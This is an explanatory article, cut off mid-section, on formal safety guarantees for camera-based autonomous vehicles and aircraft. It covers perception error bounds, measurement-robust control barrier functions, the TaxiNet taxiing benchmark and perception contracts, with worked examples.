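# Verifying perception modules: error bounds on observations as a condition of formal safety guarantees

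## Why a safety proof depends on what the sensors report

A perception module is the software in a self-driving car, an aircraft or a robot that turns raw sensor data into the quantities the rest of the machine needs, such as the distance to the car ahead or the vehicle's position in its lane. In most current systems it is a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from numerical settings fitted to example data. Verifying a perception module means establishing a limit on how wrong its output can be. Engineers want that limit because mathematical safety proofs for such machines usually assume it. The proof shows that the machine stays safe if the module's error stays within the limit, and somebody then has to show that it does.

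Waymo's driverless cars have covered more than 200 million miles on public roads, according to *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). That record is evidence about the conditions the cars have met. Formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and machines, aims to cover every condition that a mathematical description allows, including those no car has met yet.

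### The closed loop

*Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system as a loop of four parts. A sensor, usually a camera, produces an observation, such as an image. The perception module uses the observation to estimate the state, meaning the quantities needed to control the vehicle, such as its position, speed and distance to an obstacle. The controller turns the estimate into a command, such as a steering angle. The physical system moves in response, which changes its state, and the sensor then produces the next observation.

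Engineers call this cycle a closed loop, and an error in it affects what the network sees next. If the network estimates that the car is 30 cm further left than it really is, the controller steers right, which changes the camera's view. The network's error on the new image may be larger or smaller than the last. A good score on a fixed set of photographs therefore cannot show that the car will stay on the road.

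Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, write the state as a list of numbers x and the estimate as x̂ = x + e, where the estimation error e can differ from state to state. They describe the safe set, which the system must never leave, by a function h that is zero or positive exactly when the state is in the set. For a car that must keep at least 5 m from the obstacle ahead, h is the distance in metres minus 5. The system is safe if every motion that starts in the safe set stays in it, but the controller has to keep it there using only x̂.

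One state can produce many different images. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, make this explicit by writing one turn of the loop as a single equation:

next state = D(x, C(P(x, w)))

Here P is the camera, which produces an image from the state x and the environment w. The environment includes the weather, the appearance of the car ahead and whatever else is on the road. C computes a command from the image, and D describes how the vehicle moves in response. An experiment in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) shows how much w can matter. From the same starting state, the same network steered a taxiing aircraft correctly in the morning and off the runway at night.

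### What a formal guarantee is, and why it is conditional

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) identifies three inputs that a formal proof of safety needs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to prove. The verifier determines whether the property holds and, if it does not, usually produces a counterexample, a sequence of events in which the property fails. A proof that the property holds covers every case that the two models allow, which simulation cannot do. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) simulated an aircraft from nine starting positions in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. The aircraft stayed on the runway every time, but they declined to call that a guarantee because the nine simulations left all other paths unexamined.

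The proof is about the models, though, not the vehicle itself. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025), a survey of the assumptions behind such proofs, separates an abstract guarantee, which holds for the model, from an operational guarantee, which holds for the real machine in its real environment. If the abstract guarantee holds and the assumptions are true of the machine, the operational guarantee follows, so the proof is a conditional guarantee. If an assumption is false, the vehicle may crash even though the theorem is correct. Safety proofs assume things about tyre grip, brake delay and the behaviour of other drivers. For a machine that steers by camera, they also assume an error bound, which is a stated limit on the estimation error.

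Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* explains the idea with an imprecise speedometer. If the dial is never off by more than 5 mph, a driver who keeps the needle at or below 45 never exceeds a 50 mph limit. This holds however the dial works. The rule can make the car slower than necessary, since a dial that reads 5 mph high holds it to 40. But if cold weather makes the dial read 8 mph low, the car can travel at 53 while the driver follows the rule, because the guarantee depends on the error staying within 5 mph.

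In an autonomous vehicle, the perception module replaces the dial, the error bound replaces the 5 mph, and the controller keeps the margin. Luca Carlone of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Quanta Magazine that perception does not have to be perfect, only good enough not to endanger safety. He added that control modules use well-established technology but act on perception results that nobody has guaranteed. Most of the difficulty lies in justifying the error bound rather than subtracting it, because the error of a camera network varies with light, weather and place. A speedometer's error is easier to bound, since a workshop can test the speedometer against a better instrument and expect much the same error on the next road.

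### Two limits that both go by the name of noise bound

Papers on this subject use "noise bound" to mean two different things, and a reader who confuses them will think a proof guarantees far more than it does.

An input-noise bound limits how much an image may be disturbed. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) defines local robustness, the property usually paired with such a bound. A network is locally robust at an image if its output changes by less than ε whenever every pixel changes by less than δ. This property compares the network's output on the disturbed image with its output on the original, but not with the vehicle's true position. A network that returned zero for every image would therefore be robust, even though its output would give no information about where the vehicle is.

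A safety proof relies on an error bound, which limits the distance between the estimate and the true state. This bound can fail even when the input has no noise.

Boeing's experimental TaxiNet system uses a neural network to estimate, from wing-camera images, how far an aircraft is from the runway's centreline and which way it points. A hand-written controller steers using those estimates. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) ran the system more than 4,000 times in a flight simulator, varying the time of day, clouds, rain and starting position. They added no noise to the images, so any bound on input noise held trivially. The aircraft was supposed to come within 1.5 m of the centreline in 10 seconds and stay there. It did so in 55.2% of the runs and left the runway in 9.1%.

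The failures occurred because the network did badly in dim early-morning light and where another runway crossed the aircraft's. On clear afternoons, the aircraft's own shadow moving across the image also caused errors, and turning off shadows in the simulator removed the afternoon fluctuations. To find out which component was at fault, Fremont and colleagues repeated the failed runs with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates. Every run then met the requirement. The controller was sound as long as its input was accurate, as a conditional guarantee would have stated, but the network's estimation error was too large for the condition to hold.

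Robustness to pixel noise is worth having, and methods for proving it are useful in larger safety arguments. But Katz and colleagues note that a limit on pixel noise leaves out changes such as different lighting or skid marks on the runway. A shadow, for example, changes a few hundred pixels by a large amount, so a small per-pixel limit excludes it.

### Why the perception module is the hard part

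Engineers can draw on decades of work in control theory and verification to analyse controllers and vehicle dynamics. They have much less to draw on for perception, partly because the networks and their inputs are so large. According to Mitra and colleagues, the networks can have billions of parameters, which rules out formal verification for most realistic state-of-the-art ones. A modest colour image of 200 by 360 pixels contains 216,000 numbers. Many proof methods for small systems cut the range of each variable into slices and check every combination. Katz and colleagues did this for an aircraft with two state variables, using 128 slices for each, which gave 16,384 cells to check. Doing the same for a grey image of only 128 pixels would require 128 to the power of 128 cells, a number with 270 digits.

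Better algorithms can get around some of that. The other obstacle is that nobody can write down what the network should do in terms of its input. Cai and colleagues give the example of requiring the network to answer "5 m" for every image of a car 5 m ahead. Proving this would first require defining the set of all such images, in every colour, weather and street, and there is no known way to do that mathematically. *CAMUS* (2019), a paper on building specifications with simulators, notes more generally that any grid of pixel values is technically an image, but few make sense, and there is no way to describe which ones do. Similarly, to check that the software found every pedestrian in an image, one must already know where the pedestrians are, and an infallible method for extracting that from the image would have solved the original problem.

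Seshia and colleagues conclude that engineers should specify the behaviour of the whole vehicle, for instance a minimum distance from every object, because they can state that requirement without mentioning pixels. A requirement on the perception module can also avoid pixels. Mitra and colleagues observe that it is unrealistic to define lane markings by the colour density of pixels, but easy to require that the estimated distance from the lane's centre be within some r of the true distance. They call such a relation a perception contract when it is sufficient for the safety proof.

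Tools for verifying neural networks prove that for every input in one region, the output lies in another. The safety proof requires a relation between the network's output and the true state, but the true state is not among the network's inputs, so a network verifier cannot prove this relation alone. The proof also needs a link from states to images, which can come from the geometry of the camera and scene, from a second network that generates images, or from recorded images with known true states. The methods differ mainly in how they supply that link and in how far one can trust it.

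### The taxiing aircraft

Several experiments in this field use the same test problem, which is related to the Boeing system but has a different, very small network. Julian and colleagues built the network, and Katz and colleagues turned the problem into a verification benchmark. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett still used that benchmark in September 2026, in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*.

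A Cessna 208B Grand Caravan taxies at 5 m/s down a runway in the X-Plane 11 flight simulator, with a camera on its right wing. Software crops the sky and the aircraft's nose out of each picture, converts the rest to grey, and shrinks it to 8 by 16 pixels by dividing it into 128 boxes and averaging the 16 brightest pixels in each. This keeps the painted lines visible. It then shifts all the values so that their average is 0.5, which helps with changes in lighting. From these 128 numbers the network, which has only 32 units in its hidden layers, estimates the sideways position p, in metres from the centreline, and the heading error θ, the angle between the aircraft's direction and the runway's. A proportional law, meaning one whose response grows in proportion to the estimates, sets the steering angle φ:

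φ = −0.74 p̂ − 0.44 θ̂

The aircraft then moves according to

p ← p + v Δt sin θ

θ ← θ + (v/L) Δt tan φ

where v is the speed, L = 5 m is the distance between the front and back wheels, and Δt is the time step. In the version that Akinwande and colleagues give, the step is 0.05 seconds, the steering angle changes once a second, and the aircraft starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error of up to 10°. The runway's edges lie 10 m to either side of the centreline, so the safe set is every state with p between −10 and 10.

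Under the steering law, errors in the estimates become errors in position. With position in metres and angles in degrees, an aircraft 5 m to one side and pointing straight ahead gets a steering angle of 3.7° back towards the middle if the estimates are right. If p̂ is always 3 m too high, the steering angle is zero only when the true p is −3, so the aircraft settles on a line 3 m from the centreline while its estimated position is 0. A constant heading error of 5° has nearly the same effect, since 0.44 × 5 / 0.74 is about 3. Real errors change from image to image, and their effect is harder to work out.

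The small network performs well in ordinary simulated conditions. Across 400 runs under four kinds of cloud, Julian and colleagues found that the aircraft was on average 0.29 m from the centreline after 20 seconds. They then searched for sequences of small image disturbances that would make the network fail. When each pixel could change by up to 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1, they found a sequence that took the aircraft off the pavement in 26 steps. At 0.027 they found none, though one may still exist. The network was easiest to mislead where the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes.

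The benchmark is useful because it is small enough for exact methods but still has a camera in the loop. Success on it is weak evidence about a road vehicle, which has a much larger network and surroundings that contain more than paint and tarmac. The images also come from a simulator, and Akinwande and colleagues warn that a guarantee holds for the real system only to the extent that the sensor model is faithful.

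### The order of the work

An engineer who wants a guarantee for such an aircraft starts with the controller and works out how wrong p̂ and θ̂ can be before the aircraft might reach the runway's edge. The engineer states this tolerable error as a bound that others can test, along with the operating conditions, meaning the range of places, weather and lighting the claim covers. Someone must then show that the network meets the bound, by proof where the camera and scene can be described mathematically, and otherwise by statistics on images with known true states. Once the aircraft is in service, a monitor has to check for signs that the bound no longer holds, without access to the true state. Finally, a reviewer checks that the error shown for the network is no larger than the error the controller tolerates, and that both figures apply to the same conditions.

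## Working out how much perception error the controller can tolerate

An engineer can work out the tolerable error before training a network, because the calculation needs only the safe set, the vehicle's dynamics and the controller. Suppose a vehicle drives straight at a wall and must stay at least 2 m away. The state is the distance d to the wall. The controller sets the speed v directly, so d falls at the rate v. A camera network estimates d as d̂.

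### Control barrier functions

Here the function h, which describes the safe set, is d − 2. A controller that never let h fall would be safe, but the vehicle could then never approach the wall. A control barrier function is a less strict way of using h. It lets h fall, but only at a rate that shrinks to zero as h does:

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

Here α is a function that increases with h and is zero when h is zero. With α(h) = 0.5h, the condition becomes v ≤ 0.5(d − 2). The speed limit is 4 m/s at 10 m, 1 m/s at 4 m and zero at 2 m. A vehicle that always drives at the limit loses about 39% of its remaining margin each second, so the margin never reaches zero.

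For machines in general, engineers write the dynamics as ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u. Here ẋ is the rate at which the state changes, u is the command, f(x) is the motion that happens without any command, and g(x)u is what the command adds. The rate of change of h splits in the same way into L_f h(x), the part due to f, and L_g h(x)u, the part due to the command. The condition is then

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

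For the vehicle at the wall, L_f h is 0 because the vehicle stands still without a command, and L_g h is −1. The function h is a control barrier function if every safe state has at least one command that satisfies the condition. If a controller uses only such commands and its output changes continuously with the state, the machine stays in the safe set.

Engineers usually apply the condition as a filter. An ordinary controller outputs a command, and the filter replaces it with the nearest command that satisfies the condition. At a distance of 10 m, for example, the filter reduces a command of 6 m/s to 4 m/s and leaves a command of 3 m/s unchanged.

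### A margin for the estimation error

The filter has to use d̂ in place of d. If the network always reads 1 m too high, the rule v ≤ 0.5(d̂ − 2) lets the vehicle creep to 1 m from the wall. The natural remedy, which Dean and colleagues state first, is to allow only commands that would be safe at every state consistent with the estimate. That is hard to check for most functions h, and a fast optimiser may be unable to enforce it. They therefore evaluate the original condition at the estimate and demand a surplus:

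L_f h(x̂) + L_g h(x̂)u + α(h(x̂)) ≥ ε(L_Lfh + L_αh + L_Lgh‖u‖)

The error bound is ε, which may vary from image to image, and ‖u‖ is the size of the command. The other three symbols on the right are Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a quantity can change as the state changes. The function h is a measurement-robust control barrier function if, for every estimate the network can produce in the safe set, some command satisfies the condition with a small margin.

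An error in the state estimate can affect every term on the left, so each term has its own constant. L_Lfh limits how far the uncommanded motion can differ between the estimated state and the true one. L_αh does the same for α(h), the rate of approach that the condition allows. L_Lgh covers the effect of the command, and its contribution grows with the size of the command, ‖u‖. For example, if a vehicle approaches the wall at an angle, its speed towards the wall depends on that angle, and doubling the vehicle's speed doubles the effect of an error in the angle.

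In the head-on example, L_f h and L_g h are the same everywhere, so their constants are zero. Only α(h) = 0.5(d − 2) changes with d, by 0.5 for each metre. The surplus is therefore 0.5ε, and the rule becomes

v ≤ 0.5(d̂ − 2 − ε)

With ε = 1 m and d̂ = 10 m, the speed limit is 3.5 m/s instead of 4 m/s. A vehicle that drives at the limit with a constant error of at most 1 m comes to rest between 2 m and 4 m from the wall, depending on whether the estimate is too high or too low.

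To prove this, let c(x, u) = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u + α(h(x)). Safety requires c(x, u) ≥ 0 at the true state x, but the controller has only the estimate x̂. Since x̂ is within ε of x, the Lipschitz constants imply that c(x, u) and c(x̂, u) differ by at most ε(L_Lfh + L_αh + L_Lgh‖u‖). So if c(x̂, u) is at least this large, c(x, u) is at least zero, and safety follows from the standard control barrier function theorem.

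As with the speedometer, the argument does not depend on how the network works. But Dean and colleagues assume that the image depends only on the state and that no two states produce the same image. Outdoors, where light and weather change, one state can produce many images, and ε would have to bound the error on all of them.

Suppose now that the network overestimates the distance by 3 m while the filter still uses ε = 1 m. The safety proof no longer applies, because the error exceeds the bound it assumes. The rule permits a speed of 0.5(d + 3 − 2 − 1), or 0.5d, which reaches zero only at d = 0. The vehicle crosses the 2 m line at 1 m/s and stops only on contact with the wall. There the estimate is 3 m and the filter's condition holds exactly, so the filter does not detect the error.

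### The largest tolerable error at each state

Dean and colleagues also turn the condition round and calculate how large ε can be before no command satisfies it. A command can satisfy it by being large. The best-directed command adds ‖L_g h‖‖u‖ to the left side and εL_Lgh‖u‖ to the right, so if ‖L_g h‖ is greater than εL_Lgh, a large enough command always succeeds. A zero command can also satisfy it, provided the machine is safe enough when left alone, meaning that L_f h + α(h) exceeds ε(L_Lfh + L_αh). The error is tolerable if either approach works. Their Theorem 3 expresses this in terms of the true state:

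ε(x) < max { ‖L_g h(x)‖ / (2L_Lgh), (L_f h(x) + α(h(x))) / (2(L_Lfh + L_αh)) }

The factor of 2 appears because the error counts once in the estimate and once in the margin. The filter works with the estimate x̂, but a designer who has to state a requirement in advance works with the true state x. If the vehicle at the wall cannot reverse, only the zero command is left when it is too close, and the formula gives a tolerable error of (d − 2)/2, where d is the true distance in metres. At 10 m the network may be wrong by up to 4 m, at 4 m by up to 1 m, and at 2.5 m by up to 25 cm. When the true distance is 4 m, an error of 1 m can lower the estimate to 3 m. The rule then subtracts another metre as its margin, which leaves exactly the 2 m the vehicle needs to stand still.

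The required accuracy therefore varies with the state and is much higher close to the wall than far from it. Dean and colleagues then convert the formula into the density of training images needed around each state.

The part of the formula that relies on large commands needs more caution, because the theorem puts no limit on the size of a command and every real motor has one. If the vehicle can reverse, L_Lgh is zero and the formula sets no limit on ε. With d̂ = 2.5 m and ε = 1 m, the rule makes the vehicle back away at 0.25 m/s, which is reasonable, but with ε = 100 m it would have to back away at almost 50 m/s.

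It also handles only one safety condition at a time. Suppose a second wall stands 10 m from the first and the vehicle must stay at least 2 m from both. The safe strip is 6 m wide, and backing away from one wall means approaching the other. If ε exceeds 3 m, no speed satisfies both conditions, however strong the motor. Dean and colleagues derive a separate formula for opposing conditions like these, which they needed for their own experiment.

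### When no command satisfies the condition

If ε exceeds the tolerable error at some state, the filter's optimisation may have no solution there. This is harmless for the vehicle at the wall, which can keep d constant by standing still, so the condition is sufficient for safety but not necessary. But a car at speed cannot stop immediately and an aeroplane cannot stop in flight, so their software needs another response when the optimisation has no solution.

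The common solution is to let the filter violate the condition by a slack variable δ. The optimisation includes a penalty that grows with δ². The filter then always returns a command, but the theorem no longer covers moments when δ is above zero. Because the penalty is finite, the filter may also use a little slack where a fully safe command exists. A constant slack of 0.1 m/s would let the vehicle settle up to 20 cm inside the 2 m line. That may be acceptable, but the method does not guarantee that δ stays small.

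A more recent approach ensures that a safe command always exists. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) starts from a backup controller that respects the motors' limits, and a small backup set of states in which this controller keeps the machine safe despite estimation error. For a car, the backup could be to brake and stay stopped. The filter repeatedly uses the state estimate to predict where the backup controller would take the machine over the next few seconds, and surrounds the predicted path with a tube wide enough to contain the true path. The whole tube must lie in the safe set and end in the backup set. As long as it does, the filter can safely switch to the backup controller.

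The drawback is that the tube can be wide. In the general formula of van Wijk and colleagues, the error grows in the worst case by a factor of e^(Lτ) over τ seconds, where L combines the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics with the largest command. If L is 1 per second, an error of 1 m can grow to 7.4 m after two seconds. A machine that takes a long time to reach safety will therefore generally need more accurate perception than one that can stop quickly. The proof also assumes an exact model of the dynamics, with no wind or wheel slip.

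### The Segway experiment

Dean and colleagues tried their filter on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled machine that has to balance. The safe set limits a combination of its pitch (the angle at which it leans) and the rate at which the pitch changes. In one test, they set the measured pitch 0.2 below the true pitch. The Segway left the safe set with the standard filter but stayed inside it with the robust filter, which used ε = 0.2.

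In the other test, the estimates came from images. A fixed virtual camera filmed the Segway at 15 frames per second, and a kernel regression model estimated its position and pitch by comparing each new image with stored examples. Dean and colleagues trained the model on 800 images that covered a grid of positions and pitch angles, with deliberately noisy labels. From the same starting state, the Segway again left the safe set under the standard filter and stayed inside it under the robust filter with ε = 0.2.

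However, the largest error was 0.183 on the standard run and 0.201 on the robust run. The robust run, which shows the filter working, therefore exceeded the error bound by 0.001. The Segway presumably stayed safe because the surplus is larger than most situations need, but the theorem did not guarantee its safety on that run.

The Lipschitz constants were also estimates. Dean and colleagues sampled the relevant functions on a grid of states around the balanced position and took the steepest slope between neighbouring points. If a function is steeper between those points or beyond the grid, the sampled constant is too small. The surplus is then too small as well, and the safety proof fails even if the error stays within ε. A formal guarantee would need upper limits on the constants derived from the equations, and either a filter without slack or a proof that the slack stays at zero. The experiment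 is good evidence that a margin of roughly the right size helps, though it compares only single runs.

### Reducing the margin

The surplus comes from worst-case constants, so it often makes the machine slower than it needs to be. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) points out that as ε grows, there may also be no function h that satisfies the condition, even where an ordinary control barrier function exists. The paper instead treats an error in the estimate as an error in the command, since a wrong estimate leads to a wrong command. It requires a surplus that depends on how strongly the command affects h, for example γ₁‖L_g h‖ + γ₂‖L_g h‖², where the engineer chooses γ₁ and γ₂. If commands have no limit, every ordinary control barrier function meets this condition. The machine then stays in the original safe set as long as errors are small. Larger errors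 can take it outside that set, but it remains within an inflated set that grows with the error.

An engineer can build this controller without knowing ε, but needs ε to work out what it guarantees. With γ₁ = γ₂ = 0.25, the speed rule for the vehicle approaching the wall is v ≤ 0.5(d̂ − 3), the same as with ε = 1 m. An overestimate of 3 m still lets the vehicle reach the wall, and the inflated set for that error includes the wall.

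*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) compares filters that add a safety margin at the estimated state with filters that look for one command that is safe at every possible state. The first kind tends to allow more collisions as the error grows, while the second, which includes the Duality filter and GUARDIAN, which can use bounds on the estimate computed at run time, tends to get stuck in front of obstacles. If a robot may be slightly left or right of an obstacle's centre, the best way round depends on which side it is on, and a command that is safe in both cases may hardly move it forward.

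Rober and colleagues' filter takes the worst case of L_f h + α(h) over all possible states, but evaluates the effect of the command only at the estimate. It can fail only if that effect is different at the true state. Once the filter has chosen a command, a short calculation gives the largest possible difference. If the command satisfies the filter's condition by at least that much, the original condition holds at the true state. Rober and colleagues also trained a small neural network to imitate the worst-case calculation, and then to shrink the margin wherever simulated runs were more cautious than necessary. The learned margin has no formal guarantee.

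They tested the filters on a simulated drone with 12 state variables, which had to fly past an obstacle without tilting too far or leaving its allowed altitude range. The results below are for 1,000 flights per filter at an error level of 0.3, the higher of the two reported for the drone.

| Filter | Unsafe flights | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Standard barrier function | 17.7% | 0.47 ms |
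| Robust barrier function, γ₁ = γ₂ = 0.2 | 15.5% | 0.51 ms |
| Robust barrier function, γ₁ = γ₂ = 1.0 | 3.8% | 0.59 ms |
| Duality filter | 0% | 45.28 ms |
| Worst-case L_f h + α(h) | 0% | 2.27 ms |
| Learned margin | 0% | 0.57 ms |

The Duality filter was safe but slow to compute, and 2% of its flights failed to reach the goal in time. The comparison does not include the 2020 filter of Dean and colleagues. Rober and colleagues also ran ten trials per filter on a robot dog. Its internal sensors underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18%, and the team added a further 15 cm of sideways error. The dog avoided both obstacles in all ten trials with the learned margin, and in seven with the standard filter. Ten trials are too few to estimate a collision rate, and these trials did not use a camera. In all these tests, the errors stayed within the bound given to the filters, so the results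 do not show whether a perception network would meet such a bound.

### A learner that relies on an accurate detector

Reinforcement learning trains a program by letting it try actions and collect rewards, which is dangerous if some of the actions cause crashes. In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020) use an object detector, a network that locates objects in an image, to estimate the positions of everything relevant to safety. A monitor derived from a computer-checked proof then tests each proposed action against those positions and replaces any that fails with a randomly chosen safe action.

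Their introductory example is a vehicle that must be able to brake before an obstacle. Let D be the measured gap, v the speed, B the braking deceleration, a the proposed acceleration and T the time until the next decision. The monitor allows the action only if

2B(D − ε) > v² + (a + B)(aT² + 2Tv)

After one more period at acceleration a, the vehicle must still be able to stop with at least ε to spare. At 10 m/s, with B = 5 m/s² and T = 0.2 s, it may hold its speed if the gap is more than 12 m plus ε. To accelerate at 5 m/s², it needs a gap of more than 14.2 m plus ε. Although this vehicle has momentum, unlike the one at the wall, the perception error is still a distance to subtract from the gap.

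The safety theorem assumes that the detector places every relevant object within ε of its true position, that the model of the dynamics is correct, and that a safe action is always available. Hunt and colleagues call these assumptions mild, though they concede that absolute safety with untrusted perception is "epistemologically challenging". In four simulated tasks, the learner with the check took no unsafe actions during training, while a standard learning algorithm took between 3,733 and 13,983. The scenes were so simple that the team could train the detector on synthetic images, made by pasting one picture of each object onto a background. On a real street, a detector can miss a pedestrian completely, and a bound on the position error of detected objects does not cover that failure.

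### Generating the requirement automatically

A single ε does not distinguish between errors of the same size. Mitra and colleagues consider such a uniform bound workable in fairly stationary surroundings but too restrictive when conditions vary more. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) compute the weakest assumption instead of choosing an ε. The weakest assumption is the least demanding requirement on the network's outputs that still guarantees safety.

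They applied the method to the TaxiNet taxiing system, requiring the aircraft to stay within 8 m of the centreline and within 35° of its direction. The simplest version had left, centre and right bands for position, with boundaries 2.7 m from the centreline, and three similar bands for heading, with boundaries at about 11.7°. They modelled the controller and the aircraft as a finite set of states and transitions, in which the controller steers left, right or straight ahead. They left out the camera and the network and allowed any estimate of position and heading at any step.

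A program first confirms that this model is safe when every estimate is correct. It then works backwards from the unsafe states and rules out each estimate after which the aircraft could no longer avoid them. The remaining sequences of estimates are the weakest assumption. In the model, a network is safe if and only if it keeps to these sequences.

For an aircraft that is in the right-hand band and pointing right, the requirement permits three estimates: the correct one, one that puts the aircraft in the centre band with the correct heading, and one that gives the correct position but a nearly straight heading. In each case the controller steers left, as it should. An aircraft 7.9 m to the right may therefore appear to be 2.6 m to the left, an error of 10.5 m, without harm. But if the aircraft is 2.8 m to the right and pointing 12° to the right, an estimate of 2.6 m and 11° violates the requirement,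 because the controller would then steer straight ahead. No uniform error bound could express this requirement. It rules out the small error partly because the bands are wide, so the model treats an aircraft at 2.8 m like one at 7.9 m.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also generate an assumption that refers only to the estimates, so a monitor could check it without access to the true state. With 101 position bands, the assumption has 301 states, compared with 92,709 in the model of the controller and aircraft, and took 82 seconds to compute on a laptop. They consider it infeasible to prove that a real network satisfies the assumption, so they used 11,108 images to estimate how often the network confuses one band with another, and then calculated the probability that its outputs would violate the assumption. For both of the networks they examined, this probability approached 1 as the run grew longer,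 though more slowly for the more accurate network. An assumption about estimates alone has to forbid every sequence that might be unsafe, so a violation does not necessarily mean that the aircraft leaves the taxiway. The requirements that mention the true state are more useful during development, because engineers can test them on any single image for which they know the aircraft's true position.

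## Stating the error bound so that it can be tested

Once an engineer knows how much error the controller tolerates, they have to turn that tolerance into a requirement on the perception module. The requirement must be testable on labelled images, which are images whose true states are known.

### Forms of bound

The simplest error bound is one number for all states, such as a maximum error of 50 cm in the estimated distance. A single image with a larger error refutes it. But the number must be large enough to cover the states where the network's error is largest and small enough for the states where the controller tolerates the least error. Suppose the vehicle approaching the wall starts 10 m away and its network errs by up to 5% of the distance d. A single bound for the whole approach then has to be 50 cm. Since the controller tolerates an error of (d − 2)/2, that bound is tight enough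 only until the vehicle is 3 m from the wall. A bound of 0.05d, which varies with the state, is tight enough down to about 2.2 m.

A bound that varies with distance takes more data to test, because the engineer needs enough labelled images near every distance, not just enough in total. A bound can also vary with conditions such as rain, provided the vehicle can detect which value applies. *ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2026) computes the margin during operation from the network's uncertainty about unfamiliar measurements.

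Describing the error as a set captures its direction as well as its size. If a network always reads between 80 cm and 120 cm too far, a bound on size alone has to be 120 cm. But the set of possible errors is 40 cm wide, so a controller that subtracts a metre from each reading needs a margin of only 20 cm. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, found such bias in a lane-keeping network, whose average estimate missed the true value by amounts that depended on where the vehicle was.

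Few perception networks keep their error within a useful bound on every image, so an engineer may instead require that the bound hold with a stated probability. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) describes a more detailed version of this approach, which records how often the network gives each possible estimate for each true state. These frequencies, combined with finite models of the controller and the vehicle, form a Markov chain that a program can use to calculate the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

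All these forms describe one estimate at a time, but a controller also depends on when estimates arrive. If glare leaves the network without an output and the controller keeps using the last estimate, the error grows with every missing frame. At 15 frames per second and 4 m/s, three missing frames add 80 cm of error. The requirement should therefore limit the number of consecutive missing measurements. Limiting the average rate is not enough, because a network that misses 1% of its frames during a 15-minute drive could miss them all in one nine-second stretch.

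Delay has a similar effect, because an estimate that was exact when the camera took the image can be wrong by the time the controller uses it. A car at 30 m/s travels 3 m in a tenth of a second. The engineer can state a maximum delay separately, or testers can include delay in the estimation error by comparing each estimate with the true state at the moment the controller receives the estimate.

### Errors that a distance cannot express

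A limit on the distance between x̂ and x does not cover a car that the network fails to report, because there is then no x̂ to compare with x. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) shows such failures in simulated bad weather with YOLO, a widely used object detector. They can even lower the average position error if it is measured only on detected objects. For example, the average falls if a network stops reporting distant cars, which it locates least accurately.

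A distance bound also does not cover nonexistent objects that the network reports. It does not cover a cyclist whom the network labels as a pedestrian, because the position may be right while the controller's prediction of the cyclist's speed is wrong. It also does not cover a tracker that swaps the identities of two cars between frames. Such failures need their own requirements, such as a limit on how many consecutive frames may omit a vehicle within 50 m, and engineers often model these failures with probabilities.

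### Perception contracts

A perception contract is a relation M(x, x̂) that specifies which estimates x̂ are acceptable when the true state is x. It can express a fixed bound, a varying bound or a set of any shape. Its definition uses an invariant, a set I of states within the safe set that the vehicle never leaves as long as its estimates are correct. The contract comes with two obligations:

- **Conformance:** for every state x in I, under all the operating conditions, the network's estimate x̂ satisfies M(x, x̂).
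- **Sufficiency:** for every state x in I and every x̂ that satisfies M(x, x̂), the command that the controller computes from x̂ takes the vehicle to another state in I.

If both hold and the vehicle starts in I, its first estimate satisfies M, so its next state is also in I. The same argument applies at every later step, so the vehicle stays safe.

Either obligation is easy to meet alone. Every network conforms to a contract that accepts all estimates, but that contract proves nothing about safety. Requiring exact estimates would be sufficient for safety, but no camera network can meet that requirement. For the vehicle approaching the wall with the speed rule v ≤ 0.5(d̂ − 3), the contract d̂ ≤ d + 1 is sufficient because it keeps the speed at or below 0.5(d − 2). This contract sets no lower limit on d̂, since an underestimate only slows the vehicle down.

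Conformance depends on more than the network, because the true state x is not one of the network's inputs. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) compares x to a ghost variable, a quantity that appears in a program's proof but that the program never reads. If a mechanic remounts a car's camera 20 cm to the left, a network verifier would return the same results as before, because the network has not changed. But the estimates of lane position shift by about 20 cm, and the contract may no longer hold. Astorga and colleagues therefore use a solver to prove sufficiency, and they test conformance on images with known ground truth.

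### Building a contract from images and the controller's code

The weakest assumption that Păsăreanu and colleagues computed for the taxiing aircraft depends only on the controller and the aircraft. The contract synthesis methods also use a particular network's errors, and search for a simpler relation that fits those errors.

Hsieh and colleagues worked with a simulated Polaris GEM e2, a small electric vehicle, in a lane 4 m wide. A network called LaneNet finds the lane markings, and further software calculates the distance d from the lane's centre and the heading difference ψ. The controller sets the steering angle

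φ = ψ + arctan(Kd/v)

up to a limit of 35° either way, with K = 0.45 and v = 2.8 m/s. The team divided positions up to 1.2 m from the centre and headings up to 15° into between 40 and 160 cells and built a piece of the contract for each cell.

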